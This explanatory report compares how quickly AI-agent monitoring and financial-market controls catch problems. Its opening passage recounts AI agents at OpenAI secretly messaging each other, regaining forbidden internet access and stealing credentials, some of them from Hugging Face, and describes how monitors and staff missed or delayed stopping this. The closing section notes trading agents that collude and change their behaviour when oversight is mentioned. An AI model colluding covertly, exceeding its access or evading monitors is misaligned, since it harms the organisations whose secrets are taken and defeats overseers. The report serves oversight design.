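### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

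OpenAI's new rule addresses that decision. When a reasoning monitor finds something concerning, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule requires staff to find a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June it continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. If staff are unsure, the evaluation now pauses, which limits how long indecision can delay a pause without requiring anyone to think faster. Pausing does little harm in this setting because it mostly wastes computer time and frustrates some researchers.

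On 19 July the rule would probably have made a large difference. If the alert had paged staff at 12:03 and they had paused the run at 12:33, they would have acted more than two hours before the agents took the 956 secrets. If the notification had taken another 30 minutes, they would still have acted 100 minutes before the theft. This assumes staff knew which run to pause, and at first they did not. OpenAI is building tools for stopping evaluations by type of task or agent, so that responders could pause every likely source at once.

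It is less certain whether the rule would have worked on 27 June, because that depends on what counts as a false alert. The tool correctly detected network scanning, but responders had an explanation for it. If "it's only the hacking evaluation" is enough to dismiss an alert, staff could have met the 30-minute deadline and still let the agents continue. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. That would fix this problem, because staff would have to escalate secret messages between agents even if they could explain them.

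Meeting the deadline still depends on people answering their pages. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if staff do not respond within a short time. It would be the first part of the arrangement that could contain an agent without human action. It would also make false alarms more disruptive, since one that nobody answers at 5:00 on a Sunday would end a harmless experiment. Lee, like Nelson and colleagues, recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to shut things down.

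### Which delays faster machines would have shortened

Most of the lost time came from missing monitors, people's decisions or a lack of contact between the companies.

| Delay | Length | Main cause | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first message between agents to first security alert | 46 days | Coverage | Monitoring the reasoning of agents in research runs |
| OpenAI: first security alert to taking the package store offline | 8 days | Decision | A rule to stop when in doubt |
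| OpenAI: renewed internet access to the next alert | 11½ days | Coverage and detection | Monitoring reasoning, and alerts for forbidden internet access |
| Hugging Face: first leak to last action | 58 hours | Triage | Paging the on-call team at the weekend |
| Both: public announcement to identifying the agents | 4 days | Communication between organisations | Comparing evidence directly |
| OpenAI: alert on 19 July to first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | Triage and decision | Faster diagnosis, and a deadline for pausing |

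Faster automation would have helped most on 19 July. An AI system that traced the alert to ExploitGym within minutes could have saved part of the five and a half hours, though staff would still have had to decide to stop the run. Faster detection might also have saved some of the 58 hours at Hugging Face, but someone would still have had to read the alert. Software could have paged someone in under a second if Hugging Face had given the alert a higher priority.

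Closing the long gaps in coverage required AI, but not faster AI. No team of people could read the reasoning of tens of thousands of agents, so monitoring at that scale needed models to read it. OpenAI had such monitors but was using them mainly on other work. Extending them would have taken computing power and some engineering time and, according to OpenAI, would have given staff a warning they did not otherwise get.

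Extra speed would have achieved almost nothing in the eight days after 27 June, because responders had already identified the evaluation and the message board. An AI assistant could still have helped by reminding the leaders who restarted the evaluations on 7 July what their colleagues had found ten days earlier. It would have needed access to both teams' records, and someone would have had to take the reminder seriously.

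Software could also have helped the two companies find each other. Hugging Face had a list of the credentials the agents had taken, and OpenAI's agents had left copies in files that OpenAI could read. A program can compare two such lists in seconds, but neither company knew to ask the other for one. OpenAI looked through those files only after the alert of 19 July. The companies made the connection the same day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face about what it had found.

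## How have financial markets stopped runaway trading programs?

At OpenAI and Hugging Face, much of the delay came from people deciding what to do about an alert. The same problem arose years earlier in financial markets, because a trading program can lose money faster than its owners can decide how to respond. Regulators and exchanges responded by making many of the decisions in advance and having software carry them out.

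Markets use three main controls. Before a trading firm sends an order, software acting as a blocking monitor checks it against limits on size, price and the firm's total exposure, and rejects it if it exceeds any of them. Once orders reach an exchange, the exchange's software can halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. This limits further damage but doesn't undo earlier trades. People at the firm also watch its positions, meaning what it has bought and what it owes. They can notice problems that the limits don't cover, but they take minutes to do so, while software takes a fraction of a second.

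### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs ran out of control and cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and described what happened in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

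Knight's program SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the count, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete.

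In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight SMARS servers so that its customers could join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

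Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Knight's machines had shown signs of the fault well before that. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An AI system that read every message and had a record of the recent installation might well have linked the error to the installation in the 89 minutes before trading began. But the SEC does not say how many other automated emails the same people received, so it is hard to know how much the 97 would have stood out.

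Once trading began, Knight's senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in an internal account. Their monitoring tool, PMON, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limits, so staff had to know them already. Under the heavy load, it also lagged and gave inaccurate figures. It could not stop orders because Knight had not connected it to order entry.

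The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to SMARS. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. If the limit had been connected and the loss had shrunk in proportion, Knight would have lost about $140,000. This estimate is rough because orders already on their way to exchanges would have added to the loss, but even a hundred times that amount would have been a small fraction of the real loss.

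Knight's technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders arriving at those servers then started Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse. Disconnecting SMARS would have contained the damage without any diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have left many customers' orders unfilled. That would have been far better than losing $10 million a minute, but PMON wasn't giving staff a reliable figure for the losses.

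A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block duplicate orders and orders exceeding preset capital limits. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, but its review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

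The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check doesn't require anyone to choose a dollar limit, because SMARS should never buy 2,000 shares for a customer who ordered 1,000. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

### A five-second pause

A firm's pre-trade limits can stop its own mistakes, but a market can also collapse when many programs react to one another and none of them is faulty. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and stock market regulators, reconstructs the sequence of events.

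At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly, probably bought the first contracts and soon began to sell them on. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. By 2:45 these firms were mostly trading contracts back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program finished selling in 20 minutes. The fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same amount, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price.

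At 2:45:28 fewer than 1% of the morning's orders to buy E-Minis remained. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said that trading resumed at 1,056.75 points and the price rose to 1,097 in three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an obvious interest in praising its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. Still, prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, after falling 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause.

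The pause did not stop the fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The exchange helped end the fall without knowing which program had started it, whereas Knight's staff tried to find the cause first and made things worse.

Individual stocks fared worse than the futures. Many firms that buy and sell shares all day had built automatic pauses into their programs, and the sudden falls triggered many of these at about the same time. People then had to decide whether to restart. Firms told the CFTC and SEC that they had to consider whether the price data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel some of their trades, and whether something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading and could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume, while others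 withdrew completely. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Each firm had a good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed the buyers that the market needed. The five-second halt in Chicago didn't have this effect because it stopped the sellers too. Automated monitors for AI agents could cause a similar failure. If many companies bought similar monitors, and the same odd event led them all to shut down the companies' agents, services that depended on the agents would fail together, and people would have to restart them one by one.

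### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in individual stocks, and later replaced them with price bands. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twentieth Amendment* (2020) describes the bands as meant for events like the crash, and records that they became permanent in April 2019. The bands lie a set percentage above and below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. If trading can't continue inside the band, it stops for five minutes, which gives people time to work out whether the price moved for a real reason.

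The bands limit how fast a price can move, but not how far it can move in total. If a stock falls by 1% a minute, its price stays only about 2.5% below its five-minute average. A 5% band would never stop trading, even though the stock would lose 26% of its value in half an hour. A separate market-wide circuit breaker pauses all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7% from the previous day's close.

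On 24 August 2015, heavy selling hit the US market as it opened, and these safeguards worked badly together. The trouble centred on exchange-traded funds, which hold many stocks but trade like a single one. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders buy the fund when it is too cheap and sell it when it is too expensive. To do that, they need to know what the holdings are worth, as Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, pointed out in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016).

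On the morning of August 24, 2015, traders often lacked the stock prices they needed to value funds. The NYSE opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, according to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Other exchanges were trading some of those stocks, but the main source of prices was missing. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 19% of exchange-traded funds fell by 20% or more. Price bands then halted trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those halts were in 327 funds and similar products. A halt in a stock removes a price that traders need to value a fund, and a halt in the fund itself stops the trades that would correct its price. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five minutes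 was sometimes too short for the underlying market to settle, so trading resumed and quickly stopped again.

The halts and late openings do not explain all of the disorder. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq stock opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a paper published by the SEC, Gerig and Murphy attribute the halts in funds to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of the firms that usually take the other side. Many of the halts therefore resulted from the disorder, and the evidence shows at most that they then prolonged it.

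The market-wide circuit breaker never went off. A major fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7.8% at its lowest, but the official index fell only 5.2%. SEC staff explain that the index generally uses prices from each stock's home exchange. For NYSE stocks that had not yet opened, it was still using the previous Friday's closing prices. The circuit breaker had a clear threshold and could have acted instantly, but some of the prices it relied on were three days old. An immediate 15-minute halt might not have helped, since the fund had already risen above its opening price by 9:40.

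Regulators have since adjusted the system. An assessment published by Markets Media says that one amendment, which made reopening procedures more uniform across exchanges, should reduce repeated halts in the same stock or fund. According to State Street's *SEC Amendment 23 to NMS Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, the price bands have generally worked as designed. State Street manages exchange-traded funds, so it benefits when investors trust them, but it also had reason to complain if the bands kept disrupting its products.

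### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years after Knight's loss, Citigroup had all three controls in place. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at its London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the bank's systems handled the order.

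The trader did check the value before going on. The software was supposed to multiply the number of units by the index price of $7,684.40, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other boxes showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard limits that the trader could not override, but the trader dismissed the rest, which were soft limits, with a single click. The next window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Like the Claude Code users who approve more than nine in ten requests, the trader could have stopped the action but let it through.

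| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits cancelled them before they left the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls thus stopped about 94% of the basket by value. But some of this was luck, since the trading system rejected seven orders only because data were missing or the holiday had closed some markets. The main hard limit blocked any order above $2 billion in a single stock, but no hard limit applied to the total of the smaller orders. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had applied a limit to whole baskets since 2013. The FCA concludes that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

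Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after trading began. An index of European shares fell just over 4%, and the bank lost $48 million. The damage would probably have been much worse if the trading program had not been set to spread the sales over the whole day. The schedule was meant to keep trades near the day's average price, but it also limited how fast the program could sell.

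The people responsible for monitoring were slower than the trader. Within six seconds of trading starting, the system had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk that normally watched for them was on planned leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a team that usually looked after clients' orders. That team noticed the market falling, telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority reports that a separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

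The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while looking at the desk's overall exposure, which was about $800 million in the wrong direction and growing. Cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts. If the sales ran at a steady rate, Citigroup was selling about $100 million of shares a minute, so acting on the first alerts within two minutes would have kept the total to around $200 million. The alerts came in seconds, so there was little to gain from faster detection, but better triage could have helped. After a smaller error in 2018, Citigroup had recognised that its monitoring screen did not rank alerts by the value at stake.

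Automatic limits also need someone to maintain them. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident, in which the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup lowered the threshold back to 5% four days later, and within another week the London desk had a $4 billion limit on a whole basket. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

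### Where AI agents differ from trading programs

Trading limits can work quickly partly because the dangerous quantity is a number. A program can compare a position of $6.65 billion with a limit of $2 million without knowing why anyone placed the orders. The owner of an AI agent can similarly limit how much the agent spends, how many emails it sends or how many records it deletes. An equivalent of the check that Knight lacked would stop an agent with a £500 invoice to pay from sending out more than £500 in total, however many payments it makes.

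But a numerical limit won't prevent a single leaked password or one wrong line in an access check. Counting actions also can't establish whether the user gave permission, which was the difficulty in most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. A model has to interpret the situation, which is slower and less reliable than comparing two numbers.

Traders and exchanges can also choose their limits in advance because they know roughly what normal trading looks like. Even a loose limit can block the worst errors. Citigroup's new basket limit, for example, is about 69 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken order for $3 billion could still get past it. Setting limits for general-purpose agents is harder because their tasks vary more. Deleting 10,000 files may be right for an agent that is clearing out an archive but catastrophic for one that is writing a report.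 The user could set a separate limit for each task, but people who use an agent to save time may not want to estimate how many files it will need to delete.

Exchanges also have the advantage of controlling the place where the harm happens. The Chicago exchange could stop all E-Mini trading at once, and the price bands apply to every US stock exchange. An AI agent may use an email service, a cloud provider and a payment company in the same hour, and none of these can stop it everywhere. Its owner can revoke its access, but the agent may have obtained credentials that the owner doesn't know about, as the OpenAI agents did. Like an exchange, a company that runs a model on its own servers can shut down every copy there, but nobody can do this for a downloadable model that criminals run on their own machines.

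A short halt also does less harm in a market than in many other places. An exchange can pause between any two trades, and after five seconds everyone can trade again under the same conditions as before. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one, so its owner would need to plan safe stopping points before letting a monitor interrupt the work.

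Limits on the price and size of orders catch only errors that are unusually large or fast. A trader can manipulate a price while keeping every order within the limits, so detecting manipulation requires someone to work out what the orders were for.

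## How quickly does trading surveillance find misconduct?

Some trades are illegal only because of the trader's intent, so two people can send identical orders and only one of them may be breaking the law. Market surveillance checks for this kind of misconduct after the fact, using records of past trading.

Exchanges record every trade and every order, including changes and cancellations. In the United States, exchanges and brokers also send these records to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Software searches the records for suspicious patterns. A simple rule might flag anyone who cancels a very large order within a second of trading in the opposite direction. Other software learns what normal trading looks like and flags trading that differs. Analysts review the alerts, check what else the trader was doing, and may ask the trader's broker for an explanation. They pass serious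 cases to regulators or prosecutors, who can demand emails and other evidence.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, up from 315 billion in 2020, according to its *Key Statistics*. Over the same period, the number of suspected market abuse cases it referred to other authorities each year fell from 1,781 to 1,369, or about one referral for every 130 billion events in 2024.

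The fall in referrals does not show that surveillance got worse. If a program changes one order 50 times, it creates at least 50 events, so the number of events can double without any more misconduct. FINRA also handles some problems without a referral. For nearly a decade, FINRA's surveillance teams have told firms about problems they detect so that the firms can correct them promptly, Talib writes in *Expanding Rapid Remediation*. FINRA's table doesn't include the number of alerts, so readers can't tell from it how many false alarms analysts handle for each referral. It also doesn't show how much misconduct the software misses.

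The records can also be wrong. Goldman Sachs paid FINRA a $1.4 million fine for sending the Consolidated Audit Trail inaccurate data on 36.6 billion order events (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). That is only about a twentieth of what FINRA processes in a day, but software that searches inaccurate records can miss a real pattern or find a false one.

### Why one cancelled order proves nothing

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Suppose a share trades at about $10, and the order book, the list of orders waiting for a match, looks like this:

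| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares on offer | Shares on offer with false orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | 300 | 3,300 |
| $10.03 | | 300 | 3,300 |
| $10.02 | | 300 | 300 |
| $10.01 | | 300 | 300 |
| $10.00 | 300 | | |
| $9.99 | 300 | | |
| $9.98 | 300 | | |
| $9.97 | 300 | | |

A spoofer who wants to buy 300 shares would normally have to pay $10.01. Instead, the spoofer offers to sell 6,000 shares at $10.03 and $10.04, slightly too high for anyone to accept. There now seem to be six shares for sale for every share that buyers want. Other traders' programs predict that the price will fall, so buyers withdraw their bids at $10.00 and a seller sells the spoofer 300 shares at $9.99. The spoofer then cancels the false orders. This saves $6 each time, so a program that does it 1,000 times a day saves $6,000.

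An honest trader could leave the same record. A pension fund might offer 6,000 shares, see the price start to fall, and withdraw the offer because it does not want to sell cheaply. Market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, often keep orders at several prices and change them whenever the market moves. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that rules based only on an order's size and distance from the current price can raise false alarms. The paper's method estimates whether placing the order would have been profitable for a spoofer. It does not cover spoofers who place false orders in one asset to profit in another, which is very hard to detect unless the records identify the trader in both.

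Repeated cancellations are better evidence than a single one. If an honest trader has a 10% chance of cancelling a large order just after buying, one such cancellation means little, but 20 in a row are almost certainly not a coincidence. Even then, the pattern shows only that the trader does this systematically, and a market maker's program is systematic too, whereas US law requires proof that the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it.

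### Five minutes to notice, five years to charge

Navinder Sarao traded E-Mini futures from home in Britain. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint against him, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), describes a program that kept several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. On 27 April 2010, he offered 2,700 contracts in five orders, changed the orders 1,967 times in under seven minutes, and cancelled them all without selling any contracts. He did this 60 times that day and made about $821,000 from his other trades.

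| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | The Chicago exchange contacts Sarao about orders he enters and cancels before trading opens |
| June 2009 | Sarao asks for software that cancels his orders "if the market gets close" |
| 23 March 2010 | The exchange alerts his broker to a burst of failed trades |
| 6 May 2010 | The exchange sends him a written warning on the day of the Flash Crash |
| July 2010 | The German exchange Eurex asks whether he enters and deletes orders by hand |
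| May 2014 | He answers questions from British regulators on the CFTC's behalf |
| February 2015 | US prosecutors charge him |
| April 2015 | British police arrest him |
| November 2016 | He pleads guilty |

The exchange's alert on 23 March 2010 concerned 1,613 error messages from the previous five minutes. The FBI believes they came from traders who had tried to accept offers that Sarao had already cancelled. A compliance employee at his broker looked into the alert and found that he was using an automated program to delete a huge number of orders every second. Sarao's prosecution began almost five years later. An instant detector would have raised that first alert at most five minutes earlier.

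Sarao told the exchange that he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders do all day, and he told Eurex that he entered and deleted every order by hand. His emails from June 2009 contradict this. They are also strong evidence of intent, because an honest seller wants the market price to reach the order. Brokers' records also supported the case, showing that he used one program for more than 99% of the misleading orders and almost always used a different one for his other trades.

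But proving intent explains only part of the delay. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that the official study of the Flash Crash had relied mainly on completed trades, which left out the orders Sarao cancelled. On the day of the crash, he changed orders for more than 20 million contracts, more than everyone else in the market combined, and prosecutors say this contributed to the crash. The case began with a whistleblower who, according to the law firm Hagens Berman, had spent hundreds of hours analysing data and other information. AI could probably make that work much faster, but only if its data included the cancelled orders.

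Stopping Sarao did not require proof of intent. His broker told him that mass cancellations were "not allowed", and the exchange warned him, but he kept his access to the market. According to the CFTC (2016), he later admitted that he kept trying to manipulate the market until April 2015, two months after prosecutors had filed sealed charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts his illicit gains at at least $12.8 million. A broker could limit or suspend a suspicious account on far weaker evidence than a court requires, just as a bank freezes a card after an odd payment. But honest traders would sometimes lose business, and brokers would have to turn away customers who pay a lot of commission.

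### The orders JPMorgan's software never received

In September 2020, JPMorgan settled a spoofing case and assured regulators that it had improved its surveillance, which now covered more than 40 exchanges. Nine months later, while connecting its systems to a new exchange, the bank discovered that much of the data was missing.

The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) describes gaps in the bank's surveillance affecting at least 30 trading venues. On one US exchange, the bank's surveillance software did not receive more than 99% of order messages from 2014 to 2021, billions in total. According to JPMorgan, most of the missing messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. JPMorgan had not set up some of its data feeds correctly. Its quarterly check for missing data excluded feeds that came directly from exchanges, because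 the bank considered these a "golden source" that needed no testing.

Even a perfect detector would have missed more than 99% of any misconduct on that exchange, if it was spread evenly across the order messages. The lack of alerts could also have been mistaken for a lack of misconduct. A simple program could have found the gap by comparing the number of messages the exchange had recorded with the number that reached the surveillance software. Mandiant's advice to raise an alarm when a machine's logs stop would not have helped, because the feed had never worked properly.

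In March 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million (*In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*), and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined it about $98 million. The CFTC fined it another $200 million in May but counted $100 million of the earlier fines toward that amount, so the bank paid about $448 million in total.

The missing data may not have concealed any misconduct. In a February 2024 statement quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan said its review of the data was nearly complete and had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. The bank was reviewing its own conduct, but exchanges also run surveillance, so other people may have been monitoring the same orders. JPMorgan could review the data late because it had kept it, but if the review had found manipulation from 2014, it would have been difficult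 to compensate the people who had traded at false prices.

### What learned detectors catch

Researchers who build detectors rarely have confirmed cases to test them on. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses cases from an order by India's market regulator. The order lists days on which someone allegedly moved an index of bank shares to profit from options, which are contracts whose value depends on the index. On most of these days, the index rose sharply within minutes and then fell back.

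Chen and Hybinette trained an autoencoder, a model that learns to reproduce ordinary data and does badly on unusual data. They trained it on data from 2022, set the alarm thresholds using data from 2023, and tested it on 209 trading days in 2024. It flagged 41 days, including all 10 that the regulator had identified. If the other 31 days involved no misconduct, the false alarm rate was 16%. The model with the fewest alerts, out of seven tested, raised 26 but missed three of the regulator's 10 days.

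An analyst could easily check 41 alerts a year for one index. But a regulator that ran a detector with the same false alarm rate on 5,000 shares would get about 780 false alarms every trading day. The detector also classifies whole days, so it could not stop manipulation that lasts only minutes.

Some of the 31 unconfirmed days may have involved manipulation that the regulator did not list. Chen and Hybinette found that the model flagged them for almost the same reasons as the confirmed days, and consider this consistent with the list being incomplete. This is weak evidence, because a single model is likely to flag days for similar reasons whether or not it is right. The test also had only 10 confirmed days, so a detector that catches 70% of cases could plausibly have caught all 10 by luck.

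Detectors built for one method may miss another. On two of the 10 days, the alleged manipulator sold heavily in the last hour of trading instead of causing a sudden rise and fall. Five of the seven models missed one of those two days. Chen and Hybinette also looked for the rise-and-fall pattern in two thinly traded US shares from a 2026 court case. Their score ranked an alleged manipulation day above a randomly chosen other day 91% of the time for one share and 81% for the other. The price movements had a similar shape to those in the Indian cases but a different speed, so a regulator could not simply reuse the same thresholds.

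FINRA already uses AI extensively, including in market surveillance, according to its chief executive (reported in Jarvis 2025, *FINRA Incorporates AI Into Surveillance, Risk Reviews*). FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has new material on generative AI for the firms FINRA supervises. It also describes persistent gaps in trade surveillance, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. These sources are evidence that regulators are adopting AI, but not that AI finds more misconduct or finds it sooner.

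Generative AI could be especially useful for connecting trades with what people write about them. Sarao described his "cancel if close" function in an email to a broker nine months before the exchange's alert about his cancellations. A language model with access to both might have linked them in seconds. This method only works if the trader puts the plan in writing, and a program that learns its own strategy would leave no such email.

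### Programs that profit together without agreeing to

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error to repeat whatever has earned the most. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such programs are given an asset's true value and trade on it. The programs cannot communicate, and they base their decisions only on the asset's value and the price in the previous round. They still learn to trade less aggressively, which earns them more than they would make under competition.

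A simplified example shows why restraint is profitable. Suppose two programs have information that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| Shares each program buys | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 (competition) | $108 | $1,600 each |
| 300 and 300 (restraint) | $106 | $1,800 each |
| 450 and 300 (one breaks ranks) | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

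Both programs earn more if both hold back, but either can gain $225 in one round by buying 450 shares instead. In simulated markets with little random trading and prices that tend to stray from true values, the programs learned to deter this by all trading aggressively for a while if the price moved unexpectedly far. In the example, if both programs go back to buying 400 shares, the one that bought 450 earns $200 less per round than if both had held back, so two rounds more than cancel its gain.

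When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not use this strategy because they couldn't distinguish a rival's extra buying from random trades. They still avoided trading aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trades have more variable results, and a program that has bad luck with one may never try it again, so it never learns that the trade pays well on average. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

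A monitor looking for an agreement would find no messages between the programs and only an instruction to make money in their code. Rules that flag unusually large or cancelled orders would not help either, since these programs place smaller orders than competing traders would. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. That is a reasonable objection to using the word "collusion", but the people who sell to the programs in the example still receive $106 a share instead of $108.

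It is less clear whether this happens in real markets. Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a proof of concept, and all the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. A firm with a better program could take the profitable trades that the others avoid. Dou and colleagues reply that firms would hold back from upgrading because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink, but this seems doubtful if a firm can upgrade secretly and profit until its rivals notice. They also suggest, more plausibly, that firms may end up with similar programs because they build on the same underlying models.

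Such behaviour could develop quickly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated programs that set prices for two competing sellers. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they learned punishments that made undercutting the rival for one round unprofitable. That many rounds would take 137 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, but about 14 hours for a program that trades once a second. But results for sellers may not carry over to financial markets, where prices are much noisier.

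A regulator could test what the programs do instead of looking for an agreement. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes tests that force a rival's price up or down and record how a pricing program responds. A competitive seller may also cut its price when a rival does, so a stronger sign of collusion is that the program punishes the rival for a while and then returns to high prices. A regulator with a copy of a trading program could run the same kind of test in a simulated market by creating a sudden price movement and checking whether the program trades aggressively for a few rounds and then trades less aggressively.

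This test would not detect artificial stupidity, because programs that collude this way do not punish each other. The regulator would have to compare how much they trade with how much they would trade under competition, such as 300 shares against 400. That is hard in a real market, where nobody knows that the share is worth $112 and buying only 300 may be sensible caution. In a simulation, the regulator knows the true value and can also vary the amount of random trading. Dou and colleagues found that less random trading strengthens collusion based on punishment but weakens collusion based on faulty learning, so varying it should help the regulator tell the two apart.

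Trading agents built on language models might be easier to monitor if they talk to each other, because a monitor could read their messages. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which AI sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Instructions about oversight also changed the agents' behaviour, so a test that mentions monitoring may not show how they behave when it isn't mentioned.

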